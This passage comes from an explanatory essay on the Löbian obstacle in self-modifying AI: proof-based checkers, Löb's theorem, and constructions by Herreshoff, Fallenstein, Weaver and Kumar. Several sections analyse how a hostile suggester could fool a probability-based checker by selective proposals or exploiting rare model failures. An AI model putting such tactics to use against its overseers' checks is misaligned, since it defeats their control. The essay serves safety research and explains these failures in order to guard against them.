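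Steinhardt suggested using existing methods for the proofs. An AI system could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions, and record a link from one region to another whenever any state in the first might lead to any state in the second. The resulting diagram includes every possible transition, and perhaps some impossible ones, so if no chain of links leads to a bad region, the system is safe. Checking a finite diagram is mechanical, and the AI could restrict itself to modifications simple enough to check this way. More generally, it could require a proof of safety for every modification.

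Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started from that last idea. The difficulty was that the AI would not know the details of its distant descendants. Suppose the first AI builds a second, and so on up to the millionth. Neither the human designers nor the first AI can examine the millionth, because something much cleverer than they are will design it. They can only reason that it will be safe because its predecessor builds only safe successors, as did the one before that. Steinhardt relied on similar reasoning when he trusted an AI that demands proofs, since he assumed that a modification proved safe is in fact safe. The first AI would need to reason the same way about the second, and this is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

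Another participant asked about a less ambitious machine, a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy. A perfectly written safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. If the robot could also edit its own code, subject to the same veto, would the module really reject a change from a slow sorting method to a faster one?

An agent that acts only on what it can prove could probably replace one sorting method with another, because ordinary verification can show that the two always give the same result. A great deal of self-improvement might be of this kind. Changing the safety module itself is harder, because the current module has to evaluate whether a different module's vetoes will be good enough for plans that neither has yet seen.

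Steinhardt and Fallenstein eventually traced much of their disagreement to whether some way of reasoning exists that resembles human reasoning, avoids Löb's theorem, and is safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt thought this likely. Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely, and doubted that researchers would find such a method without looking for it. The self-improving coding agents of 2025 and 2026 support Steinhardt's view that useful self-modification doesn't require proofs. They don't show that self-modification is safe without proofs, because their designers test them where failures do little harm.

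One reader argued that MIRI had probably overestimated the importance of the Löbian obstacle, because experts in AI and theorem proving had mostly ignored it. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI had barely tried to reach those experts and hadn't yet published on the obstacle in a journal or conference. He didn't expect them to be interested anyway, because he thought strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away. Another reader suggested waiting a decade or two before judging whether the work had caught on.

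Doubts were also raised outside online comments. In a conversation published by MIRI (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator, said that he often discussed MIRI's strategy with Steinhardt and Dario Amodei and that they thought parts of it were bad. MIRI still included Vingean reflection, the problem of reasoning about a successor whose actions one can't predict, in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). It also tried to put some of the theory into practice with HOL, an existing system for writing and checking proofs. In a document published by the funder Open Philanthropy, MIRI said that one of the people doing this work was a major contributor to HOL, that an intern was trying similar things in a different kind of language, and that it was hiring a full-time researcher in the area.

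## Why can a proof be accepted from an untrusted source when a probability cannot?

The proof-based agent with the two registers could take a proof from any source, provided that a proof checker accepted it. In their paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff build on this by dividing an agent into two components. A suggester looks for promising actions and sends each one to a checker, along with a proof that the action leads to the goal G or leaves the harmless default in place. If every step of the proof follows the rules, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it does nothing.

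The suggester could be a neural network that nobody understands, or a program that an enemy wrote to make the agent put the wrong numbers in the registers. If it sends 3 and 5 with an invalid proof, the checker rejects the proof. If it finds a proof for 2 and 6 but withholds it, the agent does nothing. If it sends 2 and 6 with a valid proof, the agent reaches its goal. So if the axioms are true and the checker works, the worst a faulty or hostile suggester can do is keep the agent from acting.

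That limit is only as good as G. If G leaves something out, a hostile suggester can pick the most harmful action that satisfies it. With the valve engineer's specification, for example, it could propose leaving valve A open until the tank floods and correctly prove that the two valves are never open together.

The division also saves work for anyone who has to approve the agent, including another agent that wants to build it. They can ignore the suggester and examine only the checker, because the checker blocks any action that lacks a valid proof. They still have to know that whatever the checker accepts is true, and the Löbian obstacle arises at this step.

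### Why hidden facts can't undo a proof

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, which makes the division useful because a small checker can supervise a far more capable suggester. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explain that the division is safe for a different reason, which is that logic is monotonic, meaning that new information never overturns a conclusion already reached. If some axioms prove a statement, the same axioms with another one added still prove it, because every line of the old proof still follows from the lines before it.

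A suggester may have a lot of information that the checker lacks, such as records of how the registers behaved last week or of what the operator plans to do next. If the axioms are true, none of this can make the conclusion of the proof about 2 and 6 false, so the checker doesn't need to know what the suggester left out.

Reasoning with probabilities is non-monotonic. Suppose that 5 valves in a batch of 100 are defective, and the engineer installs one at random. The probability that it works is 0.95. Then she finds its serial number on a list of the defective valves, and the probability drops to 0. If she learns that a colleague has since repaired it, the probability rises again. She reasoned correctly at every stage. In general,

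P(G | a) > 0.9 does not imply P(G | a, e) > 0.9

where a is the action and e is a further fact. The probability given the action alone is an average over everything that e might turn out to be. For the valve, it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0, and an average above 0.9 can easily include some cases at zero.

The calculation uses ordinary monotonic logic, so it is still true that a random valve from that batch works with probability 0.95. But once the engineer has read the serial number, she should no longer act on that probability.

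### A coin that the suggester has seen

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the problem with a coin. An action pays $50 if the coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, and the checker approves any action with an expected value above $20. For a fair coin the expected value is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = $30 (the paper prints $25), so the checker approves. But if the suggester has seen the coin and proposes the action only when it landed tails, every action the checker approves pays $10.

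This calculation is easier to check than almost any proof. The checker makes no mistake in it, and the suggester has sent nothing false. Over 1,000 tosses, three different suggesters would produce roughly the following results.

| Suggester | Proposals | Checker's expected value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't seen the coin and always proposes | 1,000 | $30 | $30 |
| Has seen the coin and proposes on heads | 500 | $30 | $50 |
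| Has seen the coin and proposes on tails | 500 | $30 | $10 |

If the action costs $20 to take, the suggester that proposes it on tails costs the agent about $5,000, while doing nothing costs nothing. A hostile suggester can now do more harm than by causing inaction.

A suggester that hasn't seen the coin can't do this kind of damage, however malicious its designer, because its proposals don't depend on how the coin landed. If a suggester has to supply proofs and the axioms are true, extra information can only help it find more good actions. When it supplies probabilities instead, extra information makes an honest suggester more useful but also makes a hostile one more dangerous, and the two suggesters' proposals look the same.

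### Picking the highest estimate

Selection can mislead a checker even when the suggester is honest and has no secret information. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the "optimizer's curse". Someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimate for each option is right on average.

For example, suppose that two projects are each worth $100, and the one with the higher estimate is chosen. Each estimate is equally likely to be $90 or $110, and the errors are independent. The higher estimate is $90 only when both are low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is $110. The chosen project's estimate therefore averages $105, so the project disappoints by $5 on average. If both estimates rested on the same assumption, and so were always high or low together, the chosen estimate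 would average $100 and there would be no disappointment on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof of the general result. Let the chosen option have estimate V and true value v, and let the option that is really best have estimate V′ and true value v′. V is at least V′, because the chosen option has the highest estimate, and v is at most v′. Therefore

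V − v ≥ V′ − v′

The right-hand side is zero on average, because the estimates don't affect which option is really best. So the average disappointment, on the left, can't be negative.

The average disappointment grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates for three options and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about two, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on LessWrong. The effect is smaller when some options really are better than others, because the highest estimate then tends to belong to the best option. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the figure is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) explain in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* that they had published 0.22 because of an error in their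 simulation.

The checker in the coin example approves anything above a threshold, and this rule has the same bias as choosing the highest value. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. If a checker approved only projects with estimates above $105, every approved project would have an estimate of $110 but be worth $100.

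### Average-case and worst-case bounds

An average-case bound limits how often something fails over a whole distribution of cases, while a worst-case bound holds in every case. The coin's $30 is an average, and its worst-case value is $10. Selection can't invalidate a worst-case bound, because the bound holds for whichever cases the suggester picks.

An average-case bound gives some protection if the suggester can't be too selective. Suppose that an action would fail in a share ε of all cases, and that the suggester proposes it in a share s of them. Even if every failing case is among the proposals, the failure rate among the proposals is at most

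ε / s

If ε is 1 in 1,000, a suggester that proposes the action in half of all cases can raise the failure rate among its proposals to at most 1 in 500. If it proposes the action in 1 case in 100, the rate could reach 1 in 10. If it proposes the action in only 1 case in 1,000, every proposal could fail. Someone who searches for the one request that makes a language model misbehave exploits an average failure rate in the same way. A checker could require the suggester to propose the action in a minimum share of cases, but it would need the total number of cases, and it would lose the benefit of a suggester that finds rare opportunities.

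Proofs also become vulnerable to selection when the axioms might be false. Suppose that valve B sticks open in one situation in 1,000. The engineer might accept that risk with an ordinary operator, but a hostile suggester with a sensor on the valve could wait until B was stuck and then propose opening A. Both liquids would flow in every time, even though the proof would be valid, because the axioms state that B shuts on command. Telling the checker that B was stuck would not invalidate the proof, because the new fact would contradict the axioms and anything can be proved from contradictory axioms.

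A small chance that the world model is wrong is an average over situations, and a hostile source can choose the situations in which the model is wrong.

### Can the checker be repaired?

The checker could fix this by calculating the expected value given everything the suggester knows. It would then calculate $10 and refuse if the coin has landed tails, or calculate $50 and approve if it has landed heads. This restores the advantage of a well-informed suggester, but the checker needs a complete record of the suggester's information from a source that the suggester can't tamper with. It also has to interpret that record, so it can no longer be a small program that ignores how the suggester works.

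Sharing the raw information may still not be enough. Suppose the payoff depends on a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with $50 for an even digit and $10 for an odd one. Both components have the definition of π, but a suggester that has spent a week computing the digit has the answer, while the checker can only assign a 50% probability to the digit being even. To get the answer itself, the checker would have to repeat the computation.

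*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, uses a strict version of this repair, in which the agent has to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. This leaves the suggester no relevant observation to withhold, but it also prevents the agent from assigning probabilities in advance. If the agent gave a quantity the value 0.7 before observing it and 1 afterwards, its axioms would imply that 0.7 = 1. So it could never bet on a coin that had not yet landed, although probabilities are mostly used for decisions of that kind. The abstract describes the paper's treatment of probability as "very crude".

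The checker could instead require that the expected value stay above $20 whatever further fact the suggester might know. Since that fact could be the outcome itself, the action would have to be worth more than $20 however the coin landed. The checker would refuse the coin bet, and also a bet that paid a million dollars 999 times out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise. This rule is safe, but it ignores the probabilities and again requires proof, here that the action will be worth more than $20 in every possible outcome.

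A milder version is limited to facts that the suggester could have known. For example, if someone tosses the coin after the suggester has committed itself, the $30 figure still holds. This recovers many good bets, but it requires an assumption about what the suggester can observe, predict or influence. If the suggester is a capable program, the checker's designer could easily underestimate these abilities.

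Ben-Haim proposes a compromise for ordinary decisions, which is to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option that can tolerate the largest error in its estimate and still reach it. He measures this tolerance as

(estimate − minimum) / size of a typical error

Suppose option A has an estimate of $30 and a typical error of $5, while B has an estimate of $40 and a typical error of $20. If the minimum is $20, A can tolerate two typical errors and B only one, so A is the better choice despite its lower estimate. If the minimum is $28, A can tolerate 0.4 typical errors and B 0.6, so B is better. Anyone who insists on getting the full estimate can't tolerate any error. The method requires no probabilities, but a hostile person suggesting the options could look for ones whose errors are much larger than typical.

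The remaining solution is to treat the proposal itself as evidence. Smith and Winkler recommended something similar for the optimizer's curse. They combine each estimate with a prior distribution, which describes how the true values vary, and then choose using the adjusted estimates. For example, if the true values of projects are normally distributed around $100 with a standard deviation of $10, and the estimation errors are normally distributed with the same spread, the best guess for a project estimated at $130 is $115, halfway between the estimate and the average. Choosing the highest adjusted estimate causes no disappointment on average, because the adjusted estimates already account for all the information used to make the choice.

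*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out that adjusting the values properly requires knowing how uncertain both the estimates and the true values are. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions would come from. One answer is a hierarchical model, which uses the whole collection of options to estimate how much the true values vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did an article the blogger co-wrote a year later. A hierarchical model works less well if a hostile suggester decides which options the checker sees, because the collection is then misleading too.

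For the coin, the checker needs a credence about the suggester. Let h be its credence that the suggester is hostile and proposes only on tails, and suppose that otherwise the suggester is honest and proposes only on heads. Given a proposal, the probability of heads is 1 − h, so the expected value is

50 × (1 − h) + 10 × h = 50 − 40h

This is above $20 as long as h is below 75%, so when the stakes are small, the checker can be quite suspicious of the suggester and still accept its proposal. But in the register example, a mistake does a million times as much harm as a success does good, so h would have to be below about one in a million. That much trust in a program nobody understands would be very hard to justify. A good record wouldn't be enough, because a hostile suggester could make a thousand honest proposals when the stakes were small and wait until they were large to make a dishonest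 one.

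## Why can a proof-based agent not fully trust an identical successor?

A proof checker protects an agent from a hostile suggester as long as the agent's axioms are true. Suppose the agent wants to build a successor with the same checker and axioms. It must first prove that the successor's actions will be good. The obvious proof has a gap, even though the agent already acts on whatever those axioms prove.

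### The parent's argument

Call the agent that does the building the parent, and call the shared axioms T. They include PA, the world model and a description of the successor's program. The successor takes an action b only after its checker accepts a proof from T of this statement:

A(b): if the successor takes b, then b leads to G or leaves the default

By the Vingean principle, the parent has to prove A(b) for every b at once.

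1. Suppose the successor takes b.
2. The successor acts only on proofs, so T proves A(b).
3. So A(b) is true.
4. The successor takes b, so by A(b), b leads to G or leaves the default.

The parent can justify step 2 by reading the successor's program, because PA can describe proofs and the programs that check them. Step 4 is ordinary logic. But to move from "T proves A(b)" to A(b) in step 3, the parent needs the further premise that whatever T proves is true.

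If the parent had the successor's proof, it could check each line and reach A(b) itself, without the premise. But when the parent is deciding whether to build the successor, no such proof exists yet, and the parent can establish only that one will exist.

If the axioms in T contradicted each other, T would prove everything, and the successor could then write the wrong numbers in the registers with a valid proof. To rule this out, the parent would have to prove that T is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent T can't prove this. (If the successor searches for a limited time, the parent could in principle examine every proof that the successor might find in that time. But then it would be doing the successor's work.)

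### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem extends Gödel's result about contradictions to every statement C that T can express. By the theorem, if T proves "if Prov(C), then C", where Prov(C) means "T proves C", then T proves C.

The proof uses three facts about Prov.

- If T proves C, then T proves Prov(C). Checking a proof is a finite computation, and arithmetic can reproduce it.
- T proves that if Prov(C → D) and Prov(C), then Prov(D). Joining the two proofs gives a proof of D.
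- T proves that if Prov(C), then Prov(Prov(C)). This is the result of carrying out the argument for the first fact inside T.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Using Gödel's numbering of formulas, we can construct a sentence L such that T proves that L is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then C".

Now suppose that T proves Prov(C) → C. Then T also proves each of the following.

1. L → (Prov(L) → C). This is half of the equivalence that defines L.
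2. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → C). T proves line 1, so it proves that line 1 is provable, and the second fact does the rest.
3. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(C)). This applies the second fact again, to the right-hand side of line 2.
4. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). This is the third fact.
5. Prov(L) → Prov(C), from lines 3 and 4.
6. Prov(L) → C, from line 5 and the supposition that T proves Prov(C) → C.
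7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
8. Prov(L), by the first fact, since T has now proved L.
9. C, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof works for any statement C. If C is "0 = 1", then Prov(C) → C is equivalent to "T is consistent", and the theorem gives Gödel's result that T can prove its own consistency only if T is inconsistent. If T proved Prov(C) → C for every C, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

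For step 3, the parent needs to prove Prov(A(b)) → A(b) for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions where it also proves A(b) itself, and the parent doesn't need the premise for those. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if T is sound, because the parent needs a proof in T that T is sound, and a sound T has no such proof.

### Successors with weaker axioms

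The parent can have the missing premise if the premise is about a different set of axioms from the parent's own. Leaving the world model aside, let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom "if PA proves C, then C" for every statement C. A parent that reasons with PA+1 can complete step 3 for a successor that reasons with PA. PA+2 adds the same axioms about PA+1, and so on. One theory trusts another if, for every statement C, it proves "if the other theory proves C, then C". PA+2 therefore trusts PA+1, which trusts PA.

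A parent that uses PA+2 can therefore build a successor that uses PA+1, which can in turn build one that uses PA. That last agent can't build another like itself, because an agent using PA can't approve one that acts on whatever PA proves. Starting from PA+1000 allows a thousand successors. Self-improvement is meant to make successors stronger, but each of these uses a weaker proof system than its parent. For example, PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and PA doesn't.

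Starting from an infinite level doesn't stop the line of successors from ending. Mathematicians continue the counting numbers with infinite ordinals, the smallest of which is ω. Let PA+ω combine PA+1, PA+2 and all the other finite levels. A parent using PA+ω can trust a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one. If it picks PA+1,000,000,000, a billion more successors can follow before the line ends. The line also ends if the parent starts from a larger ordinal, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

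### Herreshoff's descending theories

Herreshoff devised a way round this, which appears in his paper with Yudkowsky. It is an infinite sequence of theories T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, ... in which each theory trusts the next and none is weaker than PA.

The construction makes the trust depend on a search that will presumably never succeed. The search goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, checking whether each one encodes a proof of a contradiction from the standard axioms of set theory. Almost all mathematicians expect that none does. In outline, T<sub>n</sub> consists of PA and the following axioms.

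If no number up to n encodes such a proof, then whatever T<sub>n+1</sub> proves is true.

An agent that uses T<sub>5</sub> can check the numbers from 0 to 5. It finds no contradiction, so it concludes that whatever T<sub>6</sub> proves is true, and it can approve a successor that uses T<sub>6</sub>. That successor checks one more number and approves a successor that uses T<sub>7</sub>. Each check is finite, and the sequence of successors can continue indefinitely.

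These theories are consistent as long as set theory is. If a contradiction in set theory turned up at some number m, the extra axioms in T<sub>m</sub> would never apply, so T<sub>m</sub> would be no stronger than PA. T<sub>m−1</sub> would add only the true claim that T<sub>m</sub> is sound, and so on back to T<sub>0</sub>. All the theories would then be sound. So if one of them were inconsistent, set theory could prove that no such contradiction exists, which would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it can do that only if it is inconsistent.

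Every theory in the sequence, however, proves that set theory is inconsistent. If there were no contradiction, the sequence would have no last useful member, and an extension of Gödel's argument shows that a consistent theory can't be at the top of such a sequence. So T<sub>n</sub> proves that some number encodes a contradiction, although it can also prove, for each particular number, that the number doesn't encode one. Assuming that set theory is in fact consistent, the agent has proved something false. It would accept, for example, a guarantee that a program searching for the contradiction will eventually stop.

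### Safe for κ steps

Benja Fallenstein found a construction, parametric polymorphism, in which every agent uses the same theory. This theory extends PA with a symbol κ, which stands for a natural number that the axioms don't specify, and with the following rule for every statement φ.

If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Löb's theorem does not apply because the rule gives a weaker statement than the one T proved. The agents have to state their goal in terms of κ. For example, an agent in charge of the tank might act only after proving that the two valves will not be open together during the next κ steps.

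Suppose the parent considers handing the tank to a successor that follows the same standard. The successor will act only after proving that the valves will be safe for the κ steps that follow. By the rule, the parent can conclude from this that they will be safe for κ − 1 steps. The parent can also verify directly that nothing goes wrong during the handover, which takes one step. Together these cover κ steps, so the parent has met its own standard. (If κ is 0, it had nothing to prove.) The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, with the same theory, and so can every agent after that.

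The theory is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the rule never applies and the theory is just PA. If the theory is sound when κ is 5, then the rule is correct when κ is 6, so the theory is sound then too. The same reasoning works from any number to the next, so it covers every number. A person who follows this argument can conclude that the tank is safe for ever, since it is safe for κ steps however large κ is.

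The agent can't draw that conclusion. Its axioms allow κ to be 0, so it can't even prove that the valves will be safe for ten steps if this depends on trusting its successor. The construction gives the guarantee we wanted only if the agent is indifferent to how long κ steps are.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver (2013) approached the problem in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* by changing what the machine needs to act. He describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which a machine that reasons in a formal system is allowed to act when it has verified a sentence A. In each situation, the machine seems to have good enough grounds to act but can't.

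- The machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine still has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows how the check will turn out. Being able to skip the check would be naturalistic trust.
- The machine has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself would be astronomically long. Being able to act anyway would be reflective trust.
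- A is a claim about all numbers. The machine has proved that every instance of it is provable, but can't prove the general claim. Weaver calls the missing ability reflectively coherent trust.
- The machine has proved "either A is true or A is provable". Both possibilities ought to permit the action, but the machine can't establish which one holds. The missing ability is disjunctive trust.

An obvious repair is to let "A is provable" permit whatever A permits. This handles the assistant and the very long proof, but not the other two situations. We also cannot delete every mention of provability. PA proves the statement "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent". Deleting "PA proves that" from this statement leaves "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false.

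Weaver instead adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The system may infer "A is assertible" from A, but no axiom allows the reverse, because such an axiom would imply that every justification is sound, including those that relied on the axiom itself. If every instance of a general claim is assertible, so is the general claim. Further axioms state that the system's own axioms are assertible.

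The system can then prove that everything it proves is assertible, because the axioms are assertible and any line of a proof that follows from assertible lines is assertible too. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the conclusion is "A is assertible" and not A. Weaver has to give up the law of excluded middle (that either a sentence or its negation holds) for sentences about assertibility, because with it the system could prove that "0 = 1" is assertible.

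The machine also needs a rule of conduct, which Weaver calls the box rule. Whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" also permits it. The rule deals with all four situations. It is also safe for claims about arithmetic, because Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on.

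A successor that acts for itself is harder to trust, because the parent has to guarantee in advance that all the successor's judgements will be sound. Weaver notes that one could avoid this by letting the successor think but not act. It would then be a theorem-proving assistant, which the box rule already covers. For a self-modifying machine, this might mean putting parts of its source code off limits.

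Weaver lets the successor act by counting layers of assertibility. The parent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible to κ<sub>1</sub> layers, meaning that "the goal will be achieved" holds with "it is assertible that" placed before it κ<sub>1</sub> times. The successor needs κ<sub>2</sub> layers, where κ<sub>1</sub> = κ<sub>2</sub> + 1. The parent reasons that the successor's proof must be assertible, which adds one layer to the successor's κ<sub>2</sub> and gives the parent the κ<sub>1</sub> it needs. The next successor needs κ<sub>3</sub> layers, where κ<sub>2</sub> = κ<sub>3</sub> + 1, and so on for ever.

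No sequence of ordinary numbers can fall by one for ever, but the axioms don't lead to a contradiction, because they never give any κ a value and any finite number of them can be true together. Weaver suggests thinking of κ<sub>1</sub> as an unspecified, very large number. He admits that this is "nonstandard", says the two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper are similar in character, and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

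### An operating system that replaces itself

Researchers had done little practical work on describing a proof system inside itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that focusing only on the mathematics might leave people with a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) therefore built a version of the theory in the proof system HOL4, whose higher-order logic (HOL) is much stronger than PA.

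Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish inner HOL, a mathematical description of the logic, from outer HOL, the working system that reasons about it. Their main result is an automatic procedure which, for almost any statement φ, proves in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ holds. An earlier project had proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it, meaning every consistent interpretation of its symbols. Fallenstein and Kumar constructed a particular model in which the inner symbols mean the same as the outer ones. The procedure took about 1,800 lines of code and another 1,000 of proof script.

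By Gödel's theorem, outer HOL must assume something that inner HOL does not. It assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by forming unions or by collecting all the subsets of a set. Standard set theory, if consistent, can't prove that one exists. This is another form of the PA+1 solution, and it has the same defect if used only once, because the inner system can't make the assumption itself.

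Fallenstein and Kumar's example of what it takes to repeat the step is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let Large(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The system installs version v only if it receives a proof of

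for every t, if Large(t), then Safe(t, v)

From the existence of such a proof, outer HOL can conclude

for every t, if Large(t + 1), then Safe(t, v)

So trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal. But the original system is safe for t + 1 updates if it behaves well until its first replacement and every version it can install is safe for t updates, so it is safe for t + 1 updates if Large(t + 1) holds. The extra cardinal and the extra update cancel, and the original system meets the same condition that it imposes on its replacements, which they can impose on theirs. This is model polymorphism, and it closely resembles Fallenstein's κ.

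The people who verify the original system must accept Large(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of cardinal that set theorists often assume exists. Most logicians would probably be more confident that this assumption is consistent than that the engineer's world model is correct.

The implementation uncovered a problem that the theory had not. According to MIRI, the most important difficulties came from HOL's polymorphism, its use of variables that stand for types of object. One such variable stands for the whole universe of sets that contains the model. A statement that refers to this universe can't be reflected, because the universe would have to contain itself. The obvious way to write "if there is a large cardinal, then the system is safe" refers to it, so Fallenstein and Kumar had to treat that assumption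 separately.

They also describe a much simpler system, which accepts a new version only with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and checks that the text of the replacement mechanism has not changed. People then need to establish only once that the mechanism's proof checker is sound. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later post about tiling agents, suggested a similar idea. The commenter accepted that the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but preferred research on systems with a "fixed meta level", a part that never changes, because it might be easier to prove things about them. Milawa, an existing proof checker that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, is more flexible. It lets a user replace the entire checker, given a proof that the new one accepts only what the old one could already prove. This allows faster checkers but not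 ones with stronger axioms.

A fixed mechanism is probably the right choice wherever people can accept its drawbacks. Any fault in the mechanism is permanent, and no later version can act on a better idea of what counts as a proof. *The Löbian Obstacle and why you should care* argues that the obstacle in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper is still an important idea a decade later.

### Who wants chocolate?

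The obstacle also appears in a setting with no valves or registers. Suppose each program answers whether it wants chocolate and whether it would accept a given program as its successor. Call a program good if it wants chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those accept, and so on.

Program P's goal is to get chocolate, and P accepts another program exactly when PA proves that it is good. P gives the following answers about five candidates.

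| Candidate | Is it good? | Does P accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't want chocolate and accepts nobody | No | No |
| Wants chocolate and accepts everybody | No | No |
| Wants chocolate and accepts nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Wants chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself | Yes | Yes |
| An exact copy of P | Yes | No |

P is good, because PA is sound and P accepts only programs that PA proves good. But suppose PA could prove that P is good. PA can prove that the candidate in the top row isn't good, so it could also prove that P doesn't accept that candidate, and hence that PA doesn't prove the candidate good. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, PA would then have proved its own consistency. PA can't do that, so it can't prove that P is good, and P rejects its own copy.

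A program like P that used PA+1 would accept P but reject a copy of itself. The candidate in the fourth row avoids the problem by comparing texts instead of reasoning about what a successor will do, but this works only if the successor is no improvement.

According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, an agent needs some basic trust in its successors, because it can't rule out a bad decision by modelling them unless they are less intelligent than it is. The strongest ways of providing this trust lead to inconsistency, and weaker ways can lead to endless procrastination.

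*A simple model of the Löbstacle* casts doubt on Löb's theorem as a robust basis for trust. An agent that can prove "if it is provable that continuing works out well, then it does" can use the theorem to prove that continuing works out well. But this kind of reasoning, called a Löbian cycle, can fail depending on what the agent concludes about the hypothetical case in which it continues.

### Leaving the task for tomorrow

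In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents whose future versions are an ordinary part of their environment. They showed that simple approaches either run into the Löbian obstacle or allow an agent to put off an important task for ever, a failure they call the procrastination paradox.

Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Each day, the current version can press it or leave it for the next day's version. It first considers leaving the button, and as usual needs a proof that this leads to the goal. If it trusts its successors, it can reason like this.

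1. Tomorrow's version will do something, since pressing the button is always an option that it can prove acceptable.
2. Whatever it does, it will first have proved that this leads to somebody pressing the button.
3. What it proves is true.
4. So if I leave the button today, somebody will press it.

Today's version therefore does not press the button. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

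Herreshoff's theories allow this even though they are consistent. It would be less surprising if all the versions used one theory that trusted itself, because such a theory is inconsistent. Let the version on day n use T<sub>n</sub>. Each theory trusts the next, so step 3 is available every day. The agent is confident that the button will be pressed because of the false theorem about set theory: T<sub>n</sub> proves that a contradiction will turn up at some number m. On day m the theory would no longer trust the next one, and that day's version would have to press the button itself. No such day exists, so an error about the foundations of mathematics lets the agent put off pressing the button forever.

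The same thing happens whenever a program generates an endless series of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. Every version of the agent proves that some version will press the button, but none does, so the theories can't all be sound.

Fallenstein's κ prevents this. The agent would have to prove that somebody will press the button within κ days. It can't rule out that κ is 0, which would require pressing the button today, so it can't prove that leaving the button is acceptable. The construction is therefore better suited to safety than to achievement. "Nothing goes wrong for κ steps" is trivially true when κ is 0, which leaves room for trust, but "somebody finishes the job within κ steps" isn't. Even an agent with a good reason to delegate the button would find it hard to do so.

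*Vingean reflection* mentions another solution, the consistency waterfall, which modifies Herreshoff's sequence so that each theory proves only that the next is consistent. This is weaker than proving it sound, but still enough for safety. If a successor proved that two valves will never be open together, and they were open together at some step, PA could verify that step and contradict the successor's theorem. A consistent successor therefore can't be wrong when it proves that something will never happen. It can still be wrong when it proves that somebody will eventually press the button, because no single day on which the button stays unpressed contradicts that claim. So a parent that knows only that its successor is consistent has no reason to leave the button to it.

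Weaver's agents seem able to procrastinate. A parent may activate a successor as long as the successor will take some permitted action, and activating a third agent is a permitted action. Every agent could therefore follow the rules by activating another, and the goal would never be achieved. Weaver's safety theorem covers any definite number of layers of assertibility, but κ<sub>1</sub> is not a definite number.

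### How the solutions compare

No agent could fully meet the four requirements that Weaver took up from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff by inferring A whenever A is provable in its own theory. Löb's theorem rules out this inference for the assistant's report and the very long proof. It also rules out inferring A from the disjunction "A or A is provable", because if A followed from the disjunction, it would also follow from "A is provable" alone.

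Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some formal system might satisfy the requirement about general claims. Weaver shows with a separate argument that no consistent system that includes PA can. The argument uses the claim "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1" for each number g. If g doesn't encode such a proof, a mechanical check confirms this, so the system can prove the claim. If g does encode one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim. So the system can prove that every instance is provable. If it could infer the general claim from this, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent system that includes PA can do.

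The constructions differ in what they put in the place of A.

| Construction | What the agent gets from "A is provable" | Can it put off a task for ever? |
|---|---|---|
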